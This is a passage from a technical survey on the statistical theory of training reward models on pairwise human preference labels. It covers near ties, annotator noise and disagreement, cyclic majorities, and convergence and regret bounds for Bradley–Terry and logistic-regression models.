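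Liu and colleagues also study annotators who must choose even when they see no difference. They assume that human judgments follow the Rao–Kupper model, which allows ties, and that an annotator who sees a tie picks each response with probability 1/2. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model trained on the resulting labels underestimates reward gaps, even with unlimited data. Their formula implies that small gaps shrink by a constant factor, which is 0.75 if half of annotators see a tie when two responses have equal rewards. Near ties then become about a third more common, but α remains 1. Their experiments with ties used labels from language models because human datasets with ties were scarce.

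A fixed limit on perception would instead produce exact ties. If no annotator could detect a reward gap below 0.2, all pairs with smaller gaps would be tied. With normally distributed gaps and a standard deviation of 1, that is 16% of pairs.

### Exponents below 1

The exponent α falls below 1 when rewards cluster so tightly that ∫ g(r)² dr is infinite. This could happen if a model has many almost equally good ways to refuse a request. Suppose rewards start at some minimum, and the share of responses within r of it is r^(1/4). Both responses in a pair then fall within r of the minimum with probability r^(1/2), so α is 1/2 and the guaranteed rate slows from n^(−2/3) to n^(−3/5). Clémençon and colleagues use a condition for ranking individually labelled items that likewise excludes lumps and infinite peaks, but in the distribution of the label probabilities.

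Differences between prompts can produce a milder version of the same problem. Responses to a request for a synonym may differ little in quality, whereas responses to a request for a long proof can differ a lot. Suppose the gap for each prompt is normally distributed, with a standard deviation that varies uniformly between 0 and 2 across prompts. The share of pairs with a label margin below 0.1 is then 43%, against 31% if every prompt had a standard deviation of 1. The share falls to 7.9% at a threshold of 0.01 and to 1.2% at 0.001. The first tenfold reduction in the threshold cuts the share by a factor of 5.4, which would give an apparent exponent of about 0.73, and the second cuts it by a factor of 6.8. The exponent approaches 1 at smaller thresholds, but so slowly that annotation data would be unlikely to show it.

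### Random mislabelling

The Bradley–Terry formula describes annotators who report what they prefer. Some labels are plain mistakes, for example because an annotator clicked the wrong button. Suppose a label is reversed with probability ε, whatever the pair. The preference probability in the recorded data is then (1 − ε)η + ε(1 − η), and

recorded label margin = (1 − 2ε)·(true label margin).

If annotators mislabel each pair with probability ε = 0.1, every margin shrinks by a fifth, and a unanimous preference becomes a 90/10 split. In the normal example with standard deviation 1, the share of pairs with a label margin below 0.1 rises from 31% to 39%. The accuracy ceiling, measured on labels with the same mistakes, falls from 67.5% to 64%. Guessing at random on a fraction ν of pairs has the same effect as mislabeling a fraction ν/2.

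If ε is below 1/2, the majority preference on every pair stays the same, and so does α. The Massart condition still holds, with h reduced to (1 − 2ε)h. In the argument for empirical risk minimisation, the mistakes shrink the difference in training error between two rules by the factor 1 − 2ε without reducing its sampling error. Reaching the same excess pairwise error on correct labels therefore takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels for any α, which is 56% more at ε = 0.1 and 178% more at ε = 0.2.

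For a model trained with the Bradley–Terry log loss, random mistakes can do more damage than this, because they compress large gaps more than small ones. Take four responses, A, B, C and D, with true rewards 6.1, 6, 3 and 0. Annotators compare A with D, B with C, and C with D, and reverse 10% of the labels. The model then fits a gap of 2.18 between A and D, and gaps of 1.83 between B and C and between C and D. The last two gaps put B 3.67 above D, so the model ranks B above A even with unlimited labels. Direct comparisons between A and B would work against this error, but the two are so close in quality that each label gives little information about their order.

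Mistakes that favour some kinds of response can change which response the majority chooses. If 10% of annotators always choose the longer response, they reverse the majority on every pair where the others prefer the shorter response with a label margin below about 0.056. On those pairs, more labels from the same annotators make the reward model more confident in the wrong ranking. A habit of choosing the first response shown is less harmful, because randomising the presentation order turns it into random guessing.

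### Opposed groups of annotators

A preference probability near 1/2 can occur even when no annotator is indifferent. Suppose half of annotators like detailed answers and half like short ones, and each person picks their favoured style 95% of the time. Each group has a label margin of 0.45, corresponding to a reward gap of 2.94, but a randomly drawn annotator picks the detailed answer with probability 0.5, so the pair is an exact tie in the pooled data.

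Such a division also hides quality differences that everyone agrees on. If both groups see the same additional quality gap Δ between the detailed and the short response, then for small Δ the pooled label margin grows at less than a fifth of the usual rate. Δ has to reach about 1.6, instead of 0.405, for a margin of 0.1. If quality gaps had a standard deviation of 1 and every pair set a detailed answer against a short one, 89% of pairs would have a label margin below 0.1, although the exponent would still be 1.

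Sun and colleagues rule out this situation by assuming that bias differences follow the same logistic distribution for every prompt and pair. With two opposed groups, the distribution has two peaks, and the distance between the peaks depends on how much the responses differ in style.

The Tsybakov condition depends only on η, so the cause of a near tie is irrelevant to it, but the cause matters in practice. Misordering two responses that everyone finds equally good harms no one. If opposed groups produce the tie, either order gives about half the annotators a response they clearly dislike. Vote counts cannot distinguish the two cases, since both are split close to 50/50. Distinguishing them requires knowing how strongly annotators prefer a response, or how the same annotators judge other pairs.

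### Cyclic majorities

Opposed groups can also produce cyclic majorities, even if each group ranks the responses consistently. Suppose there are three equally large groups, each following the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with the following rewards:

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Group 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

Groups 1 and 3 each prefer A to B with probability 0.953, and group 2 does so with probability 0.002. In the pooled data, η is therefore 0.636. By symmetry, 63.6% of annotators also prefer B to C, and 63.6% prefer C to A. (This is a version of Condorcet's paradox from the theory of voting.)

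All three pairs have a label margin of about 0.136, so the Massart condition holds with h = 0.13. However, theorems that require the class to contain the best rule do not apply, because the best rule here is cyclic, which no reward function can represent. Its accuracy is 63.6%, compared with 54.5% for the best reward function. Clémençon and Robbiano point out that cycles are the only such obstacle, since any pairwise ranking rule without them comes from a scoring function. Training with the Bradley–Terry log loss on equal numbers of comparisons for each pair gives all three responses the same reward, as though annotators were indifferent among them.

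Pukdee and colleagues give an exact condition under which Bradley–Terry rewards can reproduce a set of preference probabilities. One must be able to assign a positive number to each response to a prompt so that the odds of preferring one response to another equal the ratio of their numbers. For three responses, the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must therefore multiply to 1. In the example they multiply to about 5.3. The condition can also fail without a cycle, as it does under random mislabelling. A reward function may then still order every pair correctly while getting the probabilities wrong.

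Detecting a cycle takes at least three responses to the same prompt and several votes on each pair. A dataset with two responses per prompt therefore can't show whether cyclic majorities are common.

### Evidence that disagreement is substantive

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) counts disagreement from inattention and unclear guidelines as noise, which better procedures can reduce, and disagreement from differences in belief or experience as signal. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of work on annotator disagreement, separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it cannot.

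The most detailed evidence on preference data comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which studied the individual labels behind two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and could call one response significantly or slightly better, or declare a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each response separately from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger one as significant. They called a pair diverging if annotators preferred different responses, excluding pairs with only ties and slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

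A diverging pair need not be a near tie. If η is 0.8 and there are no ties, four annotators disagree 59% of the time. Stronger evidence comes from pairs on which some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other, which made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2. People who find two responses about equally good have little reason to call either one significantly better. The HelpSteer2 figure is weaker evidence because it depends on subtracting separate ratings, and errors in both ratings can add up to a two-point difference.

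To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues developed a list of ten causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of them then classified 50 more pairs from each, sometimes assigning several causes to one pair. The most common causes were:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous task | 20% | 22% |
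| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not annotation errors. Their classification only partly supports this, because it shows what the researchers thought annotators could reasonably have disagreed about. In the classification, "errors" are mistakes in the model's responses, which some annotators may have missed or considered minor. None of the ten causes is careless labeling, so the study does not provide an estimate of ε.

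Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models can detect disagreement between annotators. They trained a model to predict ratings from the combined HelpSteer2 labels. On average, its predicted ratings for the two responses differed by 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better one, 1.34 when they had strong opposing preferences, and 0.86 when most declared a tie. A reward model can thus predict a large gap for a pair that divides annotators, so its scores are an unreliable way to count near ties. Models that predicted a distribution of rewards were better at distinguishing pairs that divided annotators from pairs with high agreement. This suggests that the text of the responses partly indicates which pairs will divide people, but it would also partly indicate which are equally good.

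### Crowd workers and experts

The preference probability also depends on who is in the annotator pool. If 80% of crowd workers and 20% of experts prefer the first response, a pool with equal numbers of both has η = 0.5. The label margin is at most 0.1 whenever crowd workers make up between one third and two thirds of the pool. A pool of only experts would have the opposite majority from a pool of only crowd workers.

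Two crowd workers and two screened experts labeled each MultiPref pair. The preprint *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares the two groups on the 2,885 pairs where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The groups gave different labels, counting ties as a label, on 23.6% of these pairs, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. In a comparison on MT-Bench, the benchmark's developers and recruited experts chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 pairs.

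Chance could account for reversals at this rate. If each group had two annotators, there were no ties and η were 0.815 on every pair for both groups, the groups would choose opposite winners on 9.3% of the pairs where each was unanimous. Three language models that Jha used as judges provide stronger evidence that the groups differ. All three agreed with the crowd majority more often than with the expert majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points, which should not happen if both groups had the same preference probabilities. The groups could have different tastes, or one could label less consistently.

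Jha also found that disagreement between the groups was about as common when the two responses came from models of similar quality (48.1%) as when they came from models further apart (51.4%). If small reward gaps caused most disagreements, disagreement should be less common for models further apart. However, the six models' win rates spanned only about 20 points, so the difference between two models is a weak guide to the gap between two particular responses. MultiPref is also one of the two datasets in *Diverging Preferences*, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

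### Labels without a stable preference

A label may not reflect a lasting preference. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply research on opinion surveys to RLHF. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. People may also form a preference only when asked, and then the wording of the question or the order of the options can influence it. Two annotators may answer different questions, for instance if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other supportive.

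Annotators who answer at random shrink every margin by the same factor, as random mislabelling does, and leave the majorities unchanged. Someone whose choice varies with the context may still have a weak preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing A over B in 75% of contexts can be a reasonable training signal. But irrelevant features of the task that push many annotators in the same direction can create a clear majority where people have no preference, or reverse the majority where their preference is weak.

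Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in two datasets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, was systematic and tended in one direction. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's judgment of whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Purely random answers would pull a large panel towards an even split without changing its majority. The removed ratings were not necessarily all meaningless, since inconsistent annotators may also hold different views from the rest. Ratings of harm may also be less stable than choices between two concrete responses, and Ghafouri and colleagues expect annotators to have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. When neither is clearly better, asking the same annotator about the same pair again would help distinguish a firm minority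 taste from a guess, because a person with a firm taste should repeat the choice, while a person who guessed will change it about half the time.

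## Why near ties affect ordering and reward estimation differently

For pairs of responses sampled from one model, α is typically 1, and the best rate that empirical risk minimisation can guarantee for the excess pairwise error is then n^(−2/3). That method only counts how often a rule disagrees with the labels. Training with the log loss also fits the sizes of the reward gaps, and for that purpose near ties are valuable data. (The calculations below that name no source are derivations from the definitions and standard large-sample theory, not published theorems about preference data.)

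### What one label reveals about a reward gap

Suppose a pair has a true reward gap Δ and the model gives it a gap of s. The expected log loss on that pair is

η·log(1 + e^(−s)) + (1 − η)·log(1 + e^s).

The expected loss is lowest at s = Δ, where its second derivative is η(1 − η). A small error e in the gap therefore raises the expected loss by about η(1 − η)·e²/2, but it changes accuracy only if it gives s the wrong sign.

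The same quantity η(1 − η) is the Fisher information of one label about the gap, a standard measure of how precisely data determine an unknown number. With m votes on a pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(m·η(1 − η)). Since η(1 − η) equals 1/4 minus the square of the label margin, it is largest at an exact tie, where it is 0.25, and hardly varies among near ties, falling only to 0.24 at a label margin of 0.1.

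| Reward gap Δ | η | Information per label | Votes needed to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.1 | Votes needed for a 95% chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 400 | no correct order exists |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.249 | 401 | about 1,080 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 952 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | about 5,660 | 1 |

As the reward gap between two responses grows, it gets easier to tell which has the higher reward but harder to measure the gap. If the gap rises from 0 to 0.2, the share of annotators who prefer the first response rises by 5 percentage points. If it rises from 4 to 4.2, the share rises by only 0.3 points, because almost everyone already chooses the first response.

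### Squared error without a noise condition

If a reward model is linear in d fixed features, the gap it gives a pair is a weighted sum of the differences between the two responses' features. Fitting the weights with the log loss is then ordinary logistic regression. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, review the classical result for a correct model. The excess log loss is the expected loss of the fitted weights minus that of the true weights. As n grows, 2n times this excess approaches a chi-squared distribution with mean d, so the excess itself averages about d/(2n). Together with the curvature, this gives

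average of η(1 − η)·(error in the reward gap)² ≈ d/n.

If all true and fitted gaps lie between −R and R, the curvature is never below e^R/(1 + e^R)². Dividing by this minimum gives

mean squared error in the reward gap ≤ (d/n)·(1 + e^R)²/e^R, approximately.

The squared error of reward estimation falls as 1/n even if every pair is a near tie, with a label margin below 0.1. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives a finite-sample bound of the same order for linear reward models, also without a noise condition.

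### Large gaps and the constant

The constant that multiplies d/n in this bound grows exponentially with the range of rewards. It is 9.5 for R = 2, 57 for R = 4 and 405 for R = 6.

In some datasets, estimating the reward takes far more labels than finding the right order. Suppose the reward depends on one feature with a weight of 6, and the two responses in each pair differ by 1 in that feature. Every pair then has a label margin of 0.4975, so the Massart condition holds with nearly the largest possible h, and a few labels are enough to find the right order. Estimating the weight with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 40,500 labels, compared with 952 if the weight is 2.

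Pairs with small reward gaps reduce the number of labels needed to estimate rewards. Chardon and colleagues study normally distributed features, for which the reward gap is also normally distributed. If the gap has standard deviation B (at least e ≈ 2.7 in their theorem), on the order of B·d labels are enough for the estimate to exist with high probability. The excess log loss is then at most of order d/n, whatever B is. Earlier bounds for more general features contained a factor exponential in B. The bound improves because a normal distribution always produces some small gaps. When B is 4, only 8% of pairs have a label margin below 0.1, but they supply about 22% of the information on reward gaps. The 38% of pairs with a gap below 2 supply about 80%.

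For reward-like models with features that are not normally distributed, Chardon and colleagues assume light tails and two conditions on pairs with small gaps. The first limits how common these pairs may be, much like the Tsybakov condition with α = 1. The second, which they call the two-dimensional margin condition, requires enough small-gap pairs whose responses also differ in features that matter little to the true reward. They prove that this second condition is necessary, up to logarithmic factors, for the estimate to be as accurate as it is with normally distributed features.

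The fitted weights can be wrong in direction or in length. In a linear reward model, the direction of the weight vector determines the order of every pair, while its length only scales the reward gaps. For normally distributed features, the error in direction is at most of order √(d/(Bn)) and the error in length is at most of order √(B³·d/n). Stronger preferences (larger B) therefore make the order easier to learn but the scale of the rewards harder to estimate.

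### From reward error to ordering error

A reward model misorders a pair only if its error in estimating the reward difference is at least as large as the true gap, |Δ|, and the mistake lowers expected accuracy on that pair by at most |Δ|/2. How often the model misorders pairs depends on whether its errors are spread evenly or concentrated on the pairs with the smallest gaps.

Suppose the error is at most δ on every pair. The earlier argument for plug-in rules then carries over to reward gaps. Leaving out exact ties, and with K = C/4^α because a gap of δ means a label margin of at most δ/4,

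misordering rate ≤ K·δ^α,

excess pairwise error ≤ (K/2)·δ^(1+α).

Audibert and Tsybakov prove the corresponding inequalities for errors in η. If δ falls as n^(−1/2), the misordering rate falls as n^(−α/2) and the excess pairwise error as n^(−(1+α)/2). With α = 1, halving δ halves both the share of pairs that the model can misorder and the largest loss on each. The excess pairwise error then falls as 1/n, although the misordering rate falls only as n^(−1/2).

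The guarantee is weaker if only the mean squared error D² is known. For any threshold u, pairs with gaps of at most u contribute at most (K/2)·u^(1+α) to the excess pairwise error. On a misordered pair with a larger gap, the error e exceeds u, so the loss of accuracy is at most |e|/2, which is less than e²/(2u). Adding the two parts gives

excess pairwise error ≤ (K/2)·u^(1+α) + D²/(2u).

The best choice of u is proportional to D^(2/(2+α)). If D² is of order d/n, the excess pairwise error is then at most of order (d/n)^((1+α)/(2+α)). Splitting the misordered pairs in the same way bounds the misordering rate by (d/n)^(α/(2+α)), up to a constant.

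| α | Excess error, from average squared error | Excess error, from a limit on every pair | Misordering rate, from average squared error | Misordering rate, from a limit on every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | n^(−0.60) | n^(−0.75) | n^(−0.20) | n^(−0.25) |
| 1 | n^(−0.67) | n^(−1) | n^(−0.33) | n^(−0.50) |
| 2 | n^(−0.75) | n^(−1.5) | n^(−0.50) | n^(−1) |

If gaps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a model whose root mean squared error in the gap is 0.22 can misorder up to 44% of all pairs and lose up to 6.2 points of accuracy. This worst case occurs when the model makes errors only on pairs with gaps below 0.59 and each error is just large enough to reverse the order. If the model's error is at most 0.22 on every pair, it misorders at most 17% of pairs and loses at most 1 point.

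A linear reward model cannot concentrate its errors like this, because its error in the gap is itself a linear function of the features. In *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) call the general requirement a recovery assumption. It requires the squared error on any single case to be at most a fixed multiple of the average. They show that it generally holds for linear functions and for decision trees of limited depth.

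Pukdee and colleagues provide experimental evidence that small gaps cause misordering. They trained small networks on synthetic comparisons of 16 items, once with the original scores and once with evenly spaced scores in the same order, which raised the smallest gap to 0.125. With few comparisons, the networks ordered substantially more pairs correctly when the scores were evenly spaced, and the difference was largest on the pairs with the smallest gaps. The difference narrowed as the number of comparisons grew. They measured the misordering rate, not the excess pairwise error.

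### A worked example

When a correctly specified Bradley–Terry model with d = 100 normally distributed features is fitted to a large number n of labeled pairs, the angle between the fitted and true weight vectors is about √(d/(n·a))/s. Here s is the standard deviation of the reward gap, η is the probability that the first response in a pair is preferred, and a is the average of η(1 − η) over all pairs, which is 0.207 for s = 1 and 0.091 for s = 4. The fitted model misorders a share of pairs equal to the angle divided by π, and its excess pairwise error is about 0.1·s times the square of the angle.

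| Standard deviation of the gap | Labels | Mean squared error in the gap | Misordering rate | Excess pairwise error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.049 | 7.0% | 0.48 points |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.0049 | 2.2% | 0.048 points |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.00049 | 0.70% | 0.0048 points |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.12 | 2.6% | 0.27 points |

In the first three rows, 31% of pairs have a label margin below 0.1. The excess pairwise error still falls as 1/n, but reducing the misordering rate tenfold takes a hundred times as many labels. With 10,000 labels, the pairs the model misorders have an average label margin of only about 0.03.

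A test on human labels would show almost none of the later improvement, because accuracy is already 67.0% after 10,000 training labels and the ceiling is 67.5%. The remaining half point is about the same size as the standard error of accuracy measured on 10,000 test labels.

Raising the standard deviation of the reward gap from 1 to 4 more than doubles the squared error in the estimated gap but reduces the misordering rate from 7.0% to 2.6%. The dataset with the larger standard deviation is therefore better for picking the better response but worse for estimating reward differences.

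In this setting, no training method can make the misordering rate fall faster than n^(−1/2) in the worst case. The misordering rate is proportional to the error in the estimated direction of the weights, and Chardon and colleagues cite a lower bound on that error by Hsu and Mazumdar for normally distributed features. Up to logarithmic factors, the lower bound matches the upper bound of √(d/(Bn)).

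### Why the general worst case is n^(−2/3)

The 1/n rate in the example is consistent with the n^(−2/3) lower bound for α = 1, because that bound also covers distributions in which η has no connection to a Bradley–Terry reward.

Suppose the near ties form d groups, each with a label margin of about t, and the class of rules can order every group independently, so labels from one group give no information about another. If the groups together make up a share t^α of all pairs, each receives about n·t^α/d labels. Finding the majority preference in a group takes about 1/t² labels, so the order remains uncertain when t is below roughly (d/n)^(1/(2+α)). Misordering these groups adds about t^(1+α) to the excess error, which at that threshold gives the rate (d/n)^((1+α)/(2+α)).

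In a correct linear Bradley–Terry model, all n labels help to estimate the same d weights, which determine the order of the near ties. Only pairs with label margins below roughly √(d/n) remain uncertain. With α = 1 and 10,000 labels per weight, this threshold is about 0.01, compared with 0.046 when each group uses only its own labels. The excess pairwise error is about 20 times smaller, ignoring constants, because it grows with the square of the threshold.

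Hu and colleagues demonstrate the difference in a problem with a single unknown number. A feature x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the outcome is x plus normal noise, and the best decision depends only on the sign of x. One method estimates the cut-off between the two decisions by regression, using the averages of all features and outcomes. The other, direct minimisation, chooses the cut-off whose decisions have the lowest loss on the training data. In simulations with sample sizes n from 32 to 2,048 and 500 repetitions at each size, the expected loss fell as n^(−1.02) for regression and n^(−0.67) for direct minimisation. Cut-offs that lie between the same two neighbouring observations lead to identical decisions on the training data, so direct minimisation cannot distinguish between them.

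They prove upper bounds with these two exponents, up to logarithmic factors, for a broad range of decision problems that includes classification. They also show that no method can improve on the slower rate if the only assumption is that the best decision rule belongs to the class of rules considered. Their simulation uses numerical outcomes instead of choices, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't test it on preference labels. Developers normally train reward models with the log loss, so the faster rate is the relevant one if the model is correct.

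### Incorrect preference probabilities

When the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, minimizing the log loss can still converge quickly, but to the wrong rewards. Chardon and colleagues prove that the log loss then still exceeds that of the best weights in the model by an amount of order d/n, apart from logarithmic factors and a larger term for the confidence level. Those best weights may misorder some pairs, and more labels do not correct these errors.

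Assuming the wrong curve does not always change the order. Suppose the features are normally distributed and η increases with the true reward gap, but follows the Thurstone curve, or a curve flattened by random mislabelling, instead of the curve the model assumes. Rotating the features around the true weight vector leaves the expected log loss unchanged. Since the loss has only one minimum, the best weights must lie along the true direction. The fitted model then orders every pair correctly, though its gaps have the wrong size. Other feature distributions lack this symmetry, so random mislabelling can reverse an order, as in the earlier example with four responses.

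A small remaining error affects the two ordering measures very differently. If the gaps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a permanent error of at most 0.1 in every gap could reverse up to 8% of pairs, but it would lower accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

Larger misspecification can cancel the advantage of estimating first and deciding afterwards. Hu and colleagues tested this on a route-planning problem with 40 road segments, whose costs were polynomials of degree five in five features. They compared regression, which estimates the costs first, with a method that trains the model to choose good routes. Regression gave worse routes when both methods used a linear model, which could not represent the costs, but better routes when both used a flexible kernel model. The kernel model was not exactly correct either, so a good approximation can be enough for regression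 to do better.

### Coverage of the compared responses

A near tie gives precise information about its own reward gap, but not necessarily about the weights of a reward model. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* with two equally good responses that have almost the same features. Comparing them reveals very little about the weights, less than comparing one of them with a response that has quite different features.

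A label's information about one feature's weight is η(1 − η) times the square of the difference in that feature. If two responses differ only in one feature with a weight of 1, the information is 0.0025 for a gap of 0.1 and 0.42 for a gap of 2. It peaks at a gap of 2.4, where 92% of annotators agree. Near-duplicates therefore add little to estimates of the weights. The most useful near ties are between responses with different strengths, such as a more accurate answer and a clearer one, because the votes can be used to estimate how people weigh one quality against the other.

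The bounds on squared error also apply only to pairs like those in the training data. If the two responses in each training pair always have the same length, the model cannot learn how length affects the reward from any number of labels, and it may misorder pairs in which the lengths differ. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem in which choosing the response with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 units of expected reward however large n is, because the fitted model can overrate a response that appears rarely in the comparisons.

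### Large networks

The rate d/n assumes that the number of parameters d stays fixed as the number of labels n grows. With too few labels, some choice of weights can order every training pair as the annotators did. Scaling up those weights then always reduces the log loss, so the loss has no minimum and the fitted gaps grow without limit.

For symmetrically distributed features and coin-flip labels, the estimate does not exist, with high probability, when the number of labels n is below about twice the number of features d. Stronger preferences raise this threshold because the labels are easier to fit. For normal features, the threshold is of order B·d. A linear reward model with 4,096 features would need more than about 8,200 labels for the estimate to exist, and considerably more for d/n to be small.

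When developers train the whole network, it often has far more parameters than there are labels, so it may be able to fit every label. If it does, the size of the fitted reward gaps depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large rewards. The parameter count no longer predicts the error. In Sun and colleagues' bound for networks that take text embeddings as input, the rate depends on the smoothness of the true reward and the embedding dimension.

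Near ties still affect the two measures differently when learning is slow. In the earlier plug-in example with 10 features and α = 1, the excess pairwise error falls as n^(−0.29), but the misordering rate falls only as about n^(−0.14), apart from a logarithmic factor. For a large network, even this relationship holds only if errors do not concentrate on near ties. A flexible network can be accurate on most pairs and still have much larger errors in one region of near ties, and those errors would barely raise the average squared error.

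## What has been proved for reward models

The rates in the previous sections come from the theory of classification and logistic regression. Theorems about reward learning itself differ in which preferences they assume to be clear and in which error they limit. (Calculations below that name no source are elementary derivations or follow from the theorems' formulas. They are not published results.)

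### Clear preferences for the best response

Luo and colleagues study a reward model that scores every response on a fixed list and picks the highest-scoring one. They measure its regret, the average true reward lost by not picking the best response. Their margin condition concerns only comparisons with the best response. For each alternative on the list, the share of prompts on which its label margin against the best response is at most t must not exceed C·t^(a/(1−a)), where a lies between 0 and 1. Luo and colleagues call this parameter α, but here α is the Tsybakov exponent, which equals a/(1 − a), so a = 1/2 corresponds to α = 1.

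A dataset's overall share of near ties doesn't determine whether this condition holds. It can hold when many training pairs are ties and fail when few are. Suppose every prompt has three responses with rewards 3, 0 and 0. One pair in three is an exact tie, but the best response beats each alternative with a label margin of 0.45, so the condition holds for every value of a. If the rewards are 3, 3 and 0, the share of ties is the same, but the condition fails on every prompt because the two best responses tie.

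When a language model generates the candidates independently, the condition typically holds with a = 1/2 and no larger value, for the same reason that random pairs have α = 1. Small gaps are even more common between the two best candidates. With four candidates and normally distributed rewards, the best two are about 1.8 times as likely as a random pair to have rewards within a given small distance of each other.

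Luo and colleagues assume a fixed list of responses, each available for every prompt, with a reward that varies smoothly from prompt to prompt. The fixed list is a strong assumption for language models, because it fits a recommender system with a set catalogue better than a chatbot, whose possible answers are practically unlimited. Their bound on the squared reward error, summed over the list, also grows with the length of the list. Going from 2 responses to 100 raises the bound at least 700-fold, even if annotators compare all pairs equally often.

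### From reward error to regret

Let S be the squared error in the fitted rewards, added up over the responses and averaged over prompts. Luo and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ c·S^(1/(3−2a)),

and that without a margin condition the exponent is 1/3. An elementary argument gives larger exponents, and hence stronger bounds, in both cases.

Let L be the reward lost on one prompt. The model picks a worse response only if it scores that response at least as high as the best one. The difference in their true rewards, L, is then at most e, the sum of the absolute errors in the two scores. Since e² is at most twice the prompt's squared error, the average of L is at most √(2S). Without a margin condition, the exponent is therefore 1/2 instead of 1/3.

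With the margin condition, the split that converted squared error into excess pairwise error also works here, applied to the size of the loss. The first part, prompts with a loss of at most u, contributes at most K·u^(1+α) to the regret, where K is a constant. The second part, prompts with a larger loss, contributes at most 2S/u, because L ≤ e ≤ e²/u there. The best choice of u gives

regret ≤ c·S^((1+α)/(2+α)) = c·S^(1/(2−a)).

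The proof by Luo and colleagues is looser in the second part. It bounds the share of prompts with large errors by a multiple of S/u², then bounds the loss on each of those prompts by the largest possible reward. Bounding the loss by the error on each prompt instead would tighten the result by a factor of u.

Their first part also has a gap when the list has more than two responses. It bounds the loss by u on every prompt where the best response leads the second best by at most u, but the model might pick a third response that is much worse. Splitting prompts by the loss itself, as above, avoids this problem. The theorem is still true because, for bounded rewards, the sharper bound implies theirs up to a constant.

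| a | α | Exponent of S in the published theorem | Exponent of S from the elementary argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 3/5 | 3/4 |
| approaching 1 | approaching ∞ | 1 | 1 |

S alone cannot give better exponents than those in the last column. A model could make errors only on prompts where the lead is below u, with each error just large enough to reverse the top two responses. Its squared error would then be of order u^(2+α) and its regret of order u^(1+α).

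Luo and colleagues describe the limit a = 1 as noiseless, and with a fixed constant C the condition does force unanimous labels in that limit. But a much weaker condition is enough for a regret proportional to S. If the best response's true reward always exceeds that of any other response by at least some g, every positive loss is at least g, and the regret is at most 2S/g.

### The rate for deep networks

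For a complete learning rate, Luo and colleagues also need to know how fast S falls with the number of labelled pairs N. They assume that the true reward is a function of d inputs with smoothness β, and that annotators compare every part of the list often enough. For a suitably sized deep network trained by maximum likelihood, they show that S is at most of order N^(−β/(d+2β)), apart from logarithmic factors. The regret is then at most of order

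N^(−β/((d+2β)(3−2a))).

A larger a improves this rate but never makes it fast in the classical sense. The fraction β/(d + 2β) is below 1/2 for every finite β, and dividing it by 3 − 2a, which is at least 1, cannot raise it. So the bound falls more slowly than N^(−1/2), even with clear preferences and a very smooth reward. The same holds with 2 − a in place of 3 − 2a.

The limit comes from how Luo and colleagues bound S. They control the error by the largest difference, over all networks in the class, between the average log-likelihood on the training data and its expected value. That difference shrinks no faster than N^(−1/2) in general. A sharper analysis would use the fact that networks close to the true reward have smaller sampling errors, as in the variance argument for classification. In the smooth setting of Audibert and Tsybakov, the error falls as N^(−β/(d+2β)), so the squared error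 falls as N^(−2β/(d+2β)), twice the exponent that Luo and colleagues obtain.

The next table gives the increase in labels needed to halve the regret bound when d = 10 and β = 2, ignoring logarithmic factors. The last column assumes that the network achieves the faster squared-error rate.

| α | Published bound | With the sharper conversion to regret | With the faster squared-error rate as well |
|---|---|---|---|
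| 0 | about 2.1 million times | 16,384 times | 128 times |
| 1 | 16,384 times | about 1,450 times | 38 times |
| approaching ∞ | 128 times | 128 times | 11 times |

At the slow rate N^(−1/2), the increase would be fourfold. Even with both improvements, a fast rate at α = 1 requires β above 15. The margin condition helps in every column, but at realistic noise levels the dimension and smoothness matter more.

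The size of the network in the theorem also shows how far the bound is from practice. With 16,384 training pairs, d = 10 and β = 2, the theorem's formulas give a network about 48,000 layers deep and a million units wide. In the squared-error bound, the factors that depend on d, β, N and the number of responses multiply to about 2.7 million when there are two responses, before the remaining constants are included. Rewards usually span a few units, so the theorem gives some information about the eventual rate but almost none about the error at this sample size.

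### Simulations with ambiguous labels

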